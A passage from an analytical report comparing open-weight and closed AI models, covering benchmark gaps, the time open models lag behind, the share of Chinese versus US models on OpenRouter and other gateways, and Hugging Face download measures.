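| Building web pages | Frontend Code Arena | Behind K3 | Kimi K3, 1,679 Elo | LMArena |
| Tasks in a terminal | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Sol, 88.8 | Kimi K3, 88.3 | Moonshot |
| Real software-engineering tickets | FrontierSWE | Fable 5, 86.6 | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Moonshot |
| Professional knowledge work | GDPval-AA v2 | Fable 5, 92 Elo ahead | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis |
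| Finding several facts in a million tokens | Multi-needle retrieval | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89% | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 41% | Not stated |

The last column is partly inference, because Mozilla lists Moonshot, LMArena and Artificial Analysis as the sources for the first four comparisons without matching them to tests. The two Elo results probably come from LMArena and Artificial Analysis, which are independent, so Moonshot is the likely source for the terminal and software-engineering scores. Moonshot is also the likely source for the wins Mozilla reports for K3 on Program Bench (writing programs), SpreadsheetBench 2 and BrowseComp (web research).

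Moonshot reported a loss on FrontierSWE and concedes that K3's conversational polish still trails, so it did not report only flattering results. But a vendor chooses the test settings and the software around the model, and both can change a score. Stanford HAI notes that outside testers have found models doing worse than their developers reported. Such effects could erase a half-point difference on Terminal-Bench, so it is reasonable to call that test a draw.

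The independent results are more informative, but they conflict. K3 entered the Frontend Code Arena in first place and led in six of its seven categories. Developers voted without knowing which model had written the code, so this is good evidence that an open model was the best available for building web pages. K3's rating was 1,679, but we would also need the runner-up's rating to estimate how often K3 wins.

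On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it should win about 63% of comparisons between them, up from the 57% that Opus 4.6 could expect against GLM-5 in chat. Mozilla calls the 92-point gap the largest Elo gap among the tests it compared. For a law firm or a bank, it is probably a better guide than anything measured on web pages.

The widest gap in the table is in long-context retrieval, but that row uses DeepSeek V4-Pro as the open model, while every other row uses K3. The 41% score shows that one leading open model has trouble retrieving facts from very long documents, but K3 may not have the same weakness. The closed model in that row, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was released in February and is not the newest.

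The average is also misleading for security work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open model on that index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Whether open models are catching up depends on the choice of tests. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached on the Artificial Analysis index. The delay had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average delay had hardly changed over the whole period, staying just under five months.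 Much of the models' overall improvement had come in coding, where open models do well, so an index that weights coding heavily would make them appear to catch up faster.

Cloutier and colleagues object to any fixed set of tests for a related reason. They argue that every benchmark reflects the era in which it was made. Once the leading models get nearly everything right on an old test, the followers close the gap only because the leaders have no room left to improve. The 88s on Terminal-Bench may be an early case of this, and a harder test of the same skills could separate K3 and Sol again.

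### The position in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open model was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December, which happened to be the date of Dborin's projected tie. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps scores comparable over time, because the better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.

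Raschka measures an open model's lag at release by counting the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open model | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
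| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |

K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 4 November, is the new leader among open models with a score of 337. That is the same level as Claude Fable 5.1, but 31 points behind the leading closed model, Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, scored 323, the best result for an open model from an American company.

Open models were behind in capability at both near-ties in Mozilla's original series. When R1 was released, Arena voters rated it almost level with the leader, and people found its answers about as pleasing as o1's. But by Raschka's dates it was more than four months behind, because on a broad set of tests it had only reached a standard that closed models had met the previous September. Llama 3.1 was also more than two months behind by this count around the time the Arena gap was down to 0.5%.

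The lag also grows by a day for every day that passes without a new open release. K3.1 Pro has not become worse since November, but its lag has grown from 64 days to 93. A chart of the lag therefore has a sawtooth shape, and any single figure depends on the date chosen. Mozilla took its index scores on 1 September, a date favourable to open models because K3's weights had come out five weeks earlier. By Raschka's count, Fable 5.1 set a new level that same day, which open models did not reach until November. If the index did not yet include Fable 5.1, the three-point gap to the closed leader was probably out of date before the September edition appeared.

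Raschka's lag of 95 days runs to the release of K3's weights. Counting to 16 July, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, would give 84 days. The longer figure is the right one for anyone who needs to download the model. All these lags are relative to publicly available closed models, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

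Closed models have improved quickly since Mozilla's snapshot. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was near the top of the ECI with a score of 158. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 both scored 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

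Closed models are also uneven across different kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the new releases on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. For a company choosing a model for one kind of work, the gap between open and closed models can therefore be very different from the gap between the overall leaders, and for some work the best closed model won't be the one at the top of the index.

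An open model that caught up with the best closed models would still fall short on some work. Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. But closed models could already do a much larger body of work in the summer, and since open models lag by three months, they can probably do that work now.

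## The lead of Chinese over US models on OpenRouter

Chinese models process far more tokens on OpenRouter than US models, and some accounts put the lead at three to one. That was about right for the nine most-used models in mid-September 2026. By late November the ratio was closer to six to one. But the two countries' models handled almost the same number of requests in October.

### What "threefold" compares

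Mozilla doesn't seem to have made the threefold claim itself. Its July announcement doesn't compare Chinese and US traffic, and its September edition only counts how many of the ten most-used models are Chinese. The closest figure to a ratio is in Carey's account of the first edition, where Chinese open-weight models have more than 60% of the traffic among the ten most-used models. If US models had all the rest, a 60% share would mean a lead of only 1.5 to 1. A threefold lead would require a US share of 20%, with the other 20% going to models from other countries or unidentified developers.

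A version of the claim with token counts circulates as OpenRouter's own data. It gives Chinese models about 18 trillion tokens a week and US models 5.5 trillion, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. These counts probably cover only the top of the ranking in early summer. They add up to 23.5 trillion, too few for the whole platform at that time. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a daily tracker of OpenRouter's data, put total traffic in mid-June at about 6 trillion tokens a day, or 42 trillion a week.

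Writers often confuse the Chinese share of the top ten models' traffic with the Chinese share of the whole platform's. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary for *Fortune*, gave "more than 60%" as the Chinese share of all OpenRouter traffic, but Carey had given that figure as a share of the top ten. Aigazine reported a 61% share in February, or 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that the top ten models processed.

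These comparisons mix open and closed models. Among open models, the Chinese lead is much larger, because the most-used US models are mostly closed. In OpenRouter's ranking for the thirty days to late October, six Chinese models in the top ten processed a total of 313.6 trillion tokens. The only open model in the top ten from an identified US company, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, processed 24.8 trillion. If all six Chinese models are open, their lead is more than twelve to one. The lead in downloads is smaller, at 1.6 to 1. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models, counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of US ones by March 2026.

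### From 1.2% of tokens to a lasting lead

The early history comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, focusing on November 2024 to November 2025. The records included which model handled each request, how many tokens it used and similar details, but not what users wrote. The study counted a model as Chinese if its developer was in China, Hong Kong or Taiwan, regardless of where the user was, so a Californian company that runs its software on DeepSeek adds to the Chinese total.

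Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and had reached nearly 30% in some weeks a year later. It averaged 13.0% over the whole period, slightly less than the 13.7% for open models from the rest of the world. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%.

Aubakirova and colleagues thought open models as a group had settled at an "equilibrium" of roughly 30% of tokens, but it lasted only a few months. In Dirac's data, companies that release open models had 40% of tokens in March 2026 and 60% by mid-June. Tunguz put open models at 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to a named model.

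The one-third share in Mozilla's July announcement was also out of date. According to Shrivastava's account of the full report, it dated from late 2025, and the share had nearly doubled by the time Mozilla published the figure.

Chinese models had passed US ones by February 2026, the month of Aigazine's 61% figure. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, published in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, cites the broadcaster CNBC for a much lower Chinese share that month, 6% to 13%. Chu uses this range to illustrate corporate adoption, so it may cover only use by companies.

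The lead was unstable that spring. The financial news site Wallstreetcn counted three straight weeks with Chinese models ahead up to 22 March in *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026), so US models must have been back in the lead around the end of February. US models retook the lead in the week of 13 to 19 April, by 4.91 trillion tokens to 4.44 trillion, according to Coinlive.

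The present run began soon afterwards. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the week to 22 November was the thirtieth in a row with Chinese models ahead, so the first was the week of 27 April. OpenRouter labels the original version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with the date 23 April, four days earlier. The timing fits Tunguz's observation that demand for open models jumps with each launch and then holds at a higher level.

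### The June ranking and Owl Alpha

By June, V4 Flash was the most-used model on the platform. *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gave the monthly totals for the top three, and Shrivastava named the two models that followed.

| Rank in June 2026 | Model | Developer | Tokens in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 18.4 trillion |
| 2 | MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 14.9 trillion |
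| 3 | Hy3 Preview | Tencent | 14.8 trillion |
| 4 | MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | |
| 5 | Owl Alpha | Unnamed | |

DeepSeek's 18.4 trillion tokens cover one model for a month, while the 18 trillion in the threefold claim covers all the listed Chinese models for a week. The model's monthly total exceeded the 14.37 trillion tokens that all of DeepSeek's models together had processed in the thirteen months that Aubakirova and colleagues examined.

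Shrivastava counted Owl Alpha, a stealth model, as open-weight but not as Chinese. Mozilla's September label "Licence unconfirmed" would suit it better than "open-weight".

Owl Alpha's origin is just as uncertain. Some stealth models turn out to be Chinese. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, for example, first ran on OpenRouter as "Hunter Alpha", according to the marketing firm Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026). But the similar name is weak evidence that Owl Alpha came from Xiaomi, or even from China.

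The ratio depends considerably on whether Space Bunny Alpha, a model of unknown origin, is Chinese or American. It processed 46.9 trillion tokens in the thirty days to late October, more than any US model. Without it, Chinese models in the top ten led US ones by 4.0 to 1. The ratio would rise to 4.6 if it were Chinese and fall to 2.5 if it were American.

Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models*, reported in late July that OpenRouter's top five models of the past month were all Chinese. Minevich described July as the first time this had happened. That may be true of monthly rankings, but Chinese models had already filled the top six places in the week of 30 March to 5 April, according to the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT in *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026).

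### The weekly tallies and what they leave out

Since September, Chinese news outlets have published regular totals for the two countries. The September row below comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the October row from Chu, and the April and November rows from the Coinlive and Yicai articles above. All amounts are in trillions of tokens. Yicai's term "call volume" refers to tokens, not requests.

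| Week in 2026 | Chinese models | US models | Ratio | Whole platform | Share outside both totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–19 April | 4.4 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 20.6 | 55% |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 | 127 | 35% |
| 5–11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 172 | 39% |
| 16–22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 | 210 | 38% |

The Chinese and US totals omit more than a third of the platform's tokens each week, mainly because they cover only nine models. For each period, OpenRouter's chart shows only the top nine separately and combines all remaining models in a category called "Others". Yicai states that its November totals cover six Chinese models and three US ones. Models from Europe and elsewhere account for some of the omitted tokens.

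Chu doesn't mention a cut-off, but the same one seems to apply to the October numbers. The five leading Chinese models processed about 81.8 trillion tokens, which leaves 4.9 trillion of the Chinese total. A single Chinese model with 4.9 trillion would fit in ninth place, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 5.02 trillion.

Counting only the top nine models favours whichever country's traffic is concentrated in a few models. In November, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for 72% of the Chinese total. US traffic seems to be more spread out. Google appears to have handled about a fifth of OpenRouter's requests, but it had no model in the top ten by tokens for the month to late October, so all of its tokens would have been counted under "Others".

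Counting tokens by developer instead of by model leaves fewer out. In April, *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), from the analytics site Codesota, counted four weeks of data this way. Six Chinese developers had 52% of tokens and five US developers had 37%, a ratio of 1.4, which leaves 11% outside these two groups.

The November tally still shows that Chinese models led, because the six on the list had 53% of all tokens on the platform. The size of the lead is much less certain. If the 79.6 trillion tokens outside the top nine were split equally between the two countries, the ratio would fall from 5.8 to about 2.6. For Chinese models to have a threefold lead across the whole platform, US models could have had no more than about 42% of those tokens. In September, the Chinese models on the list had only 48% of the platform's tokens, so that week's tally alone doesn't prove that Chinese models led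 overall.

The cut-off also makes the ratio volatile, because a model that slips from ninth place to tenth no longer counts towards its country's total. In the week to 22 November, the Chinese total fell by 6.7% and the US total rose by almost 30%, which lowered the ratio from about 8 to 5.8. Tokens outside the top nine rose from roughly 60 trillion to 80 trillion in the same week, so part of the Chinese decline may have come from a change in which models made the list.

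### Tokens against requests

US companies looked much stronger in June when measured by number of requests. Google had 28.7%, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 20%, according to Shrivastava. DeepSeek took first place on 3 August from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks.

Mozilla's September edition describes August as the first month in which "an open model" led on requests. But OpenRouter's request chart adds up all of a developer's models, so the comparison is between companies. Google's weekly requests had tripled since September 2025, while DeepSeek's had grown to 12.6 times their earlier level.

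In the week beginning 19 October, DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests. A developer that is presumably Google, since Google appears nowhere else in the list, had 20.1%, and OpenAI had 18.5%. Among the developers that OpenRouter names, Chinese companies had 45.7% of requests and US companies had 44.1%. Smaller developers had another 8.3%, so either country could have had the larger total.

The two measures differ so much because of how agents work. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in 40 steps, each of which is a separate request. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent has to send the whole history again every time. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *g* more, the prompts for *n* requests add up to

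*nP* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests routinely had more than 20,000 input tokens. If an agent's first prompt has 20,000 tokens and each later prompt is 1,000 tokens longer than the one before, 40 prompts contain 800,000 + 780,000 = 1.58 million tokens. Replies of 400 tokens each, the average in the study, bring the total to about 1.6 million. The 780,000 tokens come from the growth in prompt length, and this part increases roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that works twice as long uses more than twice as many tokens.

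A short question to a chatbot might use 600 tokens for the prompt and 400 for the answer, so the bug fix uses as many tokens as 1,600 such questions. If the agent runs on a DeepSeek model and the questions go to Google, the two companies have equal token counts, but Google has 1,600 requests and DeepSeek has 40. Neither count shows how many people used the models, and OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending. Token counts also aren't fully comparable across models, because models divide the same text into tokens differently.

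Only 59,000 of the 1.58 million prompt tokens in this example are new. The rest repeat text the agent has already sent. A hosting company can store its processing of that text and reuse it at a much lower price, which is called a cache read. Yicai's September article cites an OpenRouter estimate that cache reads make up about 90% of the volume of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the leading Chinese model, so most of the tokens behind its position are repeated text. US models running agents also have cache reads, so dividing only the Chinese total by ten would not give a fair comparison with the US total.

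### Agents, price and free offers

Agents seem to have driven much of the Chinese growth. In February, Dataconomy quoted OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying that Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". By then, agents were generating more than half of the platform's output tokens. Consistent with this, the earlier study found that programming rose from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Roleplay made up about 52% of tokens for open models overall, but only about a third for Chinese open models, less than programming and technology combined.

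Price matters far more for this work than for chat. In February, MiniMax M2.5 cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25. At those prices, without any discount for repeated text, the bug fix above would cost about 49 cents with MiniMax and $8.30 with Opus. The chat question would cost less than a tenth of a cent with MiniMax and 1.3 cents with Opus. Few people would switch models to save a cent on a question, but a company running thousands of agent tasks a day has a strong reason to switch.

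The saving is worthwhile only if the quality is high enough. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find business leads, told Chan and O'Brien that most people don't need Anthropic's best models, just "something good enough". Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes companies using cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service and keeping expensive ones for their hardest problems. Companies that divide their work this way would send most of their tokens to Chinese models even if they consider US models better.

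Codesota concluded that the market was following price rather than quality, but its own estimates only partly support this. Google's models cost an average of $1.12 per million tokens, less than Xiaomi's at $1.47 or Z.ai's at $1.82. Over twelve months, however, Google's share of tokens fell from 37% to 13%, while Xiaomi's rose from nothing to 13% and Z.ai's from nothing to 6%. Low prices better explain why developers left Anthropic than why they chose Xiaomi over Google.

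Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chu that the rankings were an endorsement of Chinese models' capabilities and stability as well as their cost. Chu added that DeepSeek's performance was "particularly noteworthy" because it had raised prices in August. DeepSeek's traffic kept growing after the increase, but the increase applied to its flagship models, and the growth came from V4.1 Flash, a very cheap model released on 10 September. Cache reads on that model cost about 0.6 cents per million tokens, roughly 80% less than on similar models. At that rate, all the repeated text in the bug fix would cost less than one cent.

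Free offers played a large part in the Chinese lead in the spring. Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free from 18 March to 2 April, and Dirac excluded the model for those days because it would have distorted the market shares. Wallstreetcn included it, and in its tally the total for Chinese models in the top nine rose by 57% to 7.4 trillion tokens in the week the offer began, with MiMo-V2-Pro in first place.

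Alibaba's free Qwen3.6 Plus processed 4.6 trillion tokens in the week to 5 April. Two weeks later, when US models briefly retook the lead, the listed Chinese models together processed only 4.4 trillion. At least some of the Chinese lead in early April probably came from demand for free tokens rather than for Chinese models.

By autumn, free offers affected the ratio much less. In one week in late October, the seven Chinese models in OpenRouter's top ten processed 98.7 trillion tokens and the three US models 22.7 trillion, a ratio of 4.3. OpenRouter marked two of the ten as free, MiniMax M3.1 Flash (12.6 trillion tokens) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (5.5 trillion). Excluding both raises the ratio to 5.0, because the Nvidia model made up almost a quarter of the US total.

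## How much of the world's AI use these figures cover

OpenRouter handled roughly 180 trillion tokens a month in mid-June 2026. Google said in May that it was processing 3,200 trillion a month. Mozilla was therefore generalising from a small part of the market, whose users are unusually willing to change models, when it announced in July that open models accounted for a third of "real-world AI usage". Other data also show Chinese models leading among open ones, though by widely varying margins.

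### What a router misses

A router records only the requests that developers choose to send through it. Companies can instead send requests directly to OpenAI or Anthropic under their own contracts, or rent the same models from Amazon, Microsoft or Google as part of a cloud contract. People who type into ChatGPT or Gemini use the owner's app, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't need an intermediary.

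The figures leave out self-hosted models, which makes open models look less used than they are. The other use they leave out is mostly of closed models, but it includes some open-model use, through DeepSeek's own app and interface and through cloud companies that rent out open models.

According to Carey, Mozilla's first edition reported that Stripe handles 50 million calls a day with open models it hosts itself using vLLM, a free program for serving models. If each call used 1,000 tokens, that would be 50 billion tokens a day, a little under 1% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-June. About 120 companies with that volume would together match OpenRouter's traffic.

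A router's users also differ from other customers. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz calls OpenRouter "not the whole AI economy" but close to the point where developers can switch models quickly and compare prices daily. Cheap new models will gain share fastest among these developers, so OpenRouter may be a good early indicator of where demand is going, but it probably overstates how far the rest of the market has moved.

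### OpenRouter next to Google and OpenAI

The large companies publish token counts only occasionally, so the dates below don't match exactly. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI reported 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, not counting ChatGPT. The August figure is from OpenRouter (2026), which reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day. The other OpenRouter rows convert the daily and weekly totals from the previous section into 30-day months.

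| Traffic | Date | Tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface | October 2025 | about 260 trillion |
| OpenRouter | mid-April 2026 | 88 trillion |
| Google | May 2026 | 3,200 trillion |
| OpenRouter | mid-June 2026 | 180 trillion |
| OpenRouter | August 2026 | over 300 trillion |
| OpenRouter | mid-November 2026 | 900 trillion |

In May, OpenRouter's traffic was probably between 3% and 6% of Google's. By November it had reached 28% of Google's May total, although Google's traffic has presumably grown too. Google's count is also broader because it covers the company's own products, including the AI summaries that appear above search results even when users haven't asked for them.

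Carey describes the traffic data in the first edition as OpenRouter's "100-trillion-token dataset", which took more than a year to accumulate. In May, Google processed about that many tokens a day.

A rough calculation shows what the phrase "a third of real-world AI usage" would require. Google, OpenAI's interface and OpenRouter add up to about 3,640 trillion tokens a month, using the June figure for OpenRouter. Open models had 60% of OpenRouter's tokens by then, or 108 trillion, which is 3% of the combined total. If *x* is the open-model traffic elsewhere, in trillions of tokens a month, their share reaches a third when

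(108 + *x*) / (3,640 + *x*) = 1/3,

which gives *x* = 1,658. That is nine times OpenRouter's entire traffic in June, and the calculation leaves out ChatGPT and everything Anthropic sells directly. Self-hosted models and Chinese companies' own services could conceivably add up to that much, but nobody has counted them, and Mozilla's evidence covered only OpenRouter. In September, Mozilla at least labelled its chart of requests "Routed traffic only".

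### Vercel's gateway

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, runs a smaller router called AI Gateway. It handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, mostly from applications that customers already use, so its data are a better guide to business use than data from a marketplace where many people are experimenting. Vercel also estimates spending by valuing every request at the developer's list price.

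Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last row comes from heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), which was published on 19 October and presumably describes September.

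| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | over 70% | |

On one gateway for production applications, open models' share of tokens rose from a ninth to more than two thirds in about five months. By the autumn, Mozilla's figure of one third was far too low for this gateway too.

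The June and July shares count only four companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel calls this count conservative because it leaves out open models such as Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. All four companies are Chinese, so Vercel's "open-weight share" covers only Chinese companies and can't show whether American open models are gaining or losing share. If Vercel changed its method in August, the change may explain part of that month's jump.

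Vercel's and OpenRouter's figures differ on how US and Chinese models compare. In July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 53% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, against 36% for the four Chinese companies. On OpenRouter, Chinese models had been ahead every week since late April. The gap in spending on Vercel's gateway was far wider than the gap in tokens, with the four largest US developers taking 95% of spending in June and 89% in July.

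DeepSeek accounts for most of the early growth. Its share of Vercel's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to 22.6% in June, which means that the other three Chinese companies' combined share fell from at least 10% to about 6%. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open model in production in June, on a count that did include Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. A fairly small group of heavy users was therefore generating much of the volume. A US export-control order also kept Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the strongest closed models, offline for most of June, starting on the 12th. This probably made little difference to the token shares, since its users could fall back on Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

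The July increase in spending is better evidence that open models are taking over more demanding work. More than 90% of it went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose new models cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, so these customers wanted more than the lowest price. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* also concludes that open models are becoming a meaningful part of production work, but warns that Vercel is only one gateway and its figures don't measure market share.

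The data company Databricks publishes a third index, based on data from thousands of businesses that use its Unity Gateway. It avoids the main weakness of Vercel's index by classifying each model separately, so Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss count as open. But it compares open and closed models only among those that Databricks hosts. Its chart of open models names just three developers, Zhipu (another name for Z.ai), DeepSeek and Moonshot, and groups the rest under "Other". This suggests that these Chinese companies lead among Databricks' customers too.

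### What a download measures

Hugging Face downloads are the usual way to estimate self-hosted use, which router data doesn't include. Carey, citing the first edition of Mozilla's report, says Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family in February 2026, with 942 million downloads against 476 million. *The ATOM Report* gives the same totals but dates the overtaking to September 2025, when Qwen had 325.4 million downloads and Llama had 323.7 million.

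These totals count requests for files. If a software team's test system fetches a small Qwen model every time a programmer changes the code, fifty times a day, it adds 1,500 downloads a month. A bank that downloads DeepSeek once and uses it to answer a million customer questions adds one. Hosting companies also keep their own copies, and some users get models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

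Small models get most of the downloads because they are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads in *The ATOM Report*'s data. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. One Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had 206.8 million downloads by late May, more than eight times as many as DeepSeek-R1.

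The skew is even greater across all of Hugging Face. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article about Hugging Face's summer report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), says that among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. These figures differ from those in *The ATOM Report* largely because Hugging Face counts models of every kind, such as small programs that sort text, while *The ATOM Report* covers about 1,500 prominent language models.

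Old models also keep their download totals. Llama 3.1 8B came out in 2024 and still leads its size class with 152.4 million downloads, but Meta's models had dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used open models by August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, by contrast, reached 27.2% of the top ten's tokens in January 2026, a month after its release, without a comparable number of downloads. *The ATOM Report* argues that downloads and other usage data show the same trends, which is true for countries but not for individual companies.

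Some analysts instead count derivatives, which are new models that developers make by adapting an existing one. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a file, so derivative counts are a better sign of developers' interest, but they don't show that anyone uses the new models. *The ATOM Report* excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted its figures for June 2024.

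Derivatives also make it harder to assign models to a country. According to Wallstreetcn's article, most of the US open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted versions of Chinese models. A count based on where the publisher is headquartered would credit these to the United States.

### Popularity for a model's size

*The ATOM Report* corrects for size with a score called the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM. It sorts models into seven size classes and compares each one with others in its class at the same age:

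RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is the number of downloads that model *m* has *t* days after release. *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among the leading models in size class *b* at the same age. Using the tenth-highest count instead of an average keeps one extremely popular model from distorting the standard.

For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-place mark for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters at that age is 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B's score is 4.8. A much larger model could get the same score with far fewer downloads.

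Some American models do very well by this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19.4 after two weeks and 11.0 after 60 days, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, in the same size class, scored 6.7 after 60 days. Chinese models' lead in total downloads therefore does not extend to every size.

However, high scores are easier to get in this class because it has few strong competitors. In late May, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, and the runner-up, an older Mistral model, had 6.1 million. Chinese companies have put much of their effort into larger models. One of these models, Z.ai's GLM-5, is in the class above 250 billion parameters and scored 20.2 after 30 days, equal to gpt-oss-120b's highest score.

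RAM includes automated downloads. It can also understate the use of models that people mainly access through hosting companies, because a few companies can serve a very large model to thousands of customers with few downloads. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, scored below 1 throughout the period *The ATOM Report* covers, even though DeepSeek led OpenRouter's open models at the start of 2026.

### Hugging Face's November findings

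Hugging Face published its autumn review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. According to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), models from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers hold most places on Hugging Face's popularity list. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for Hugging Face.

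Western developers gained some ground in the autumn. Inkling-2-Mini, from the US company Thinking Machines, received 6,921 likes in 13 days, the fastest start for any Western model, and reached 17th place. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million. These are respectable numbers for new models, but likes are a poor measure of how much a model is used because a like takes only one click.

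AI agents are also starting to affect the counts. In September, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories, the pages that hold models, datasets and small applications. Growth in the number of new derivatives may therefore reflect easier automation as much as developers' preferences.

The same review also looked at research papers, a measure of use that doesn't depend on router or download data. At the latest editions of three major AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. Researchers often need to inspect or modify a model, so this is weak evidence of what businesses prefer. Better performance at science doesn't explain the lead, since the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored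 63%.

### How large the Chinese lead is

Chinese developers lead in open models by nearly every broad measure. The size of the lead depends on which models and dates the count includes.

| Measure on Hugging Face | Period | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of prominent language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 1.6 |
| Downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* | to 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 1.6 |
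| Downloads across the site | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 1.1 |

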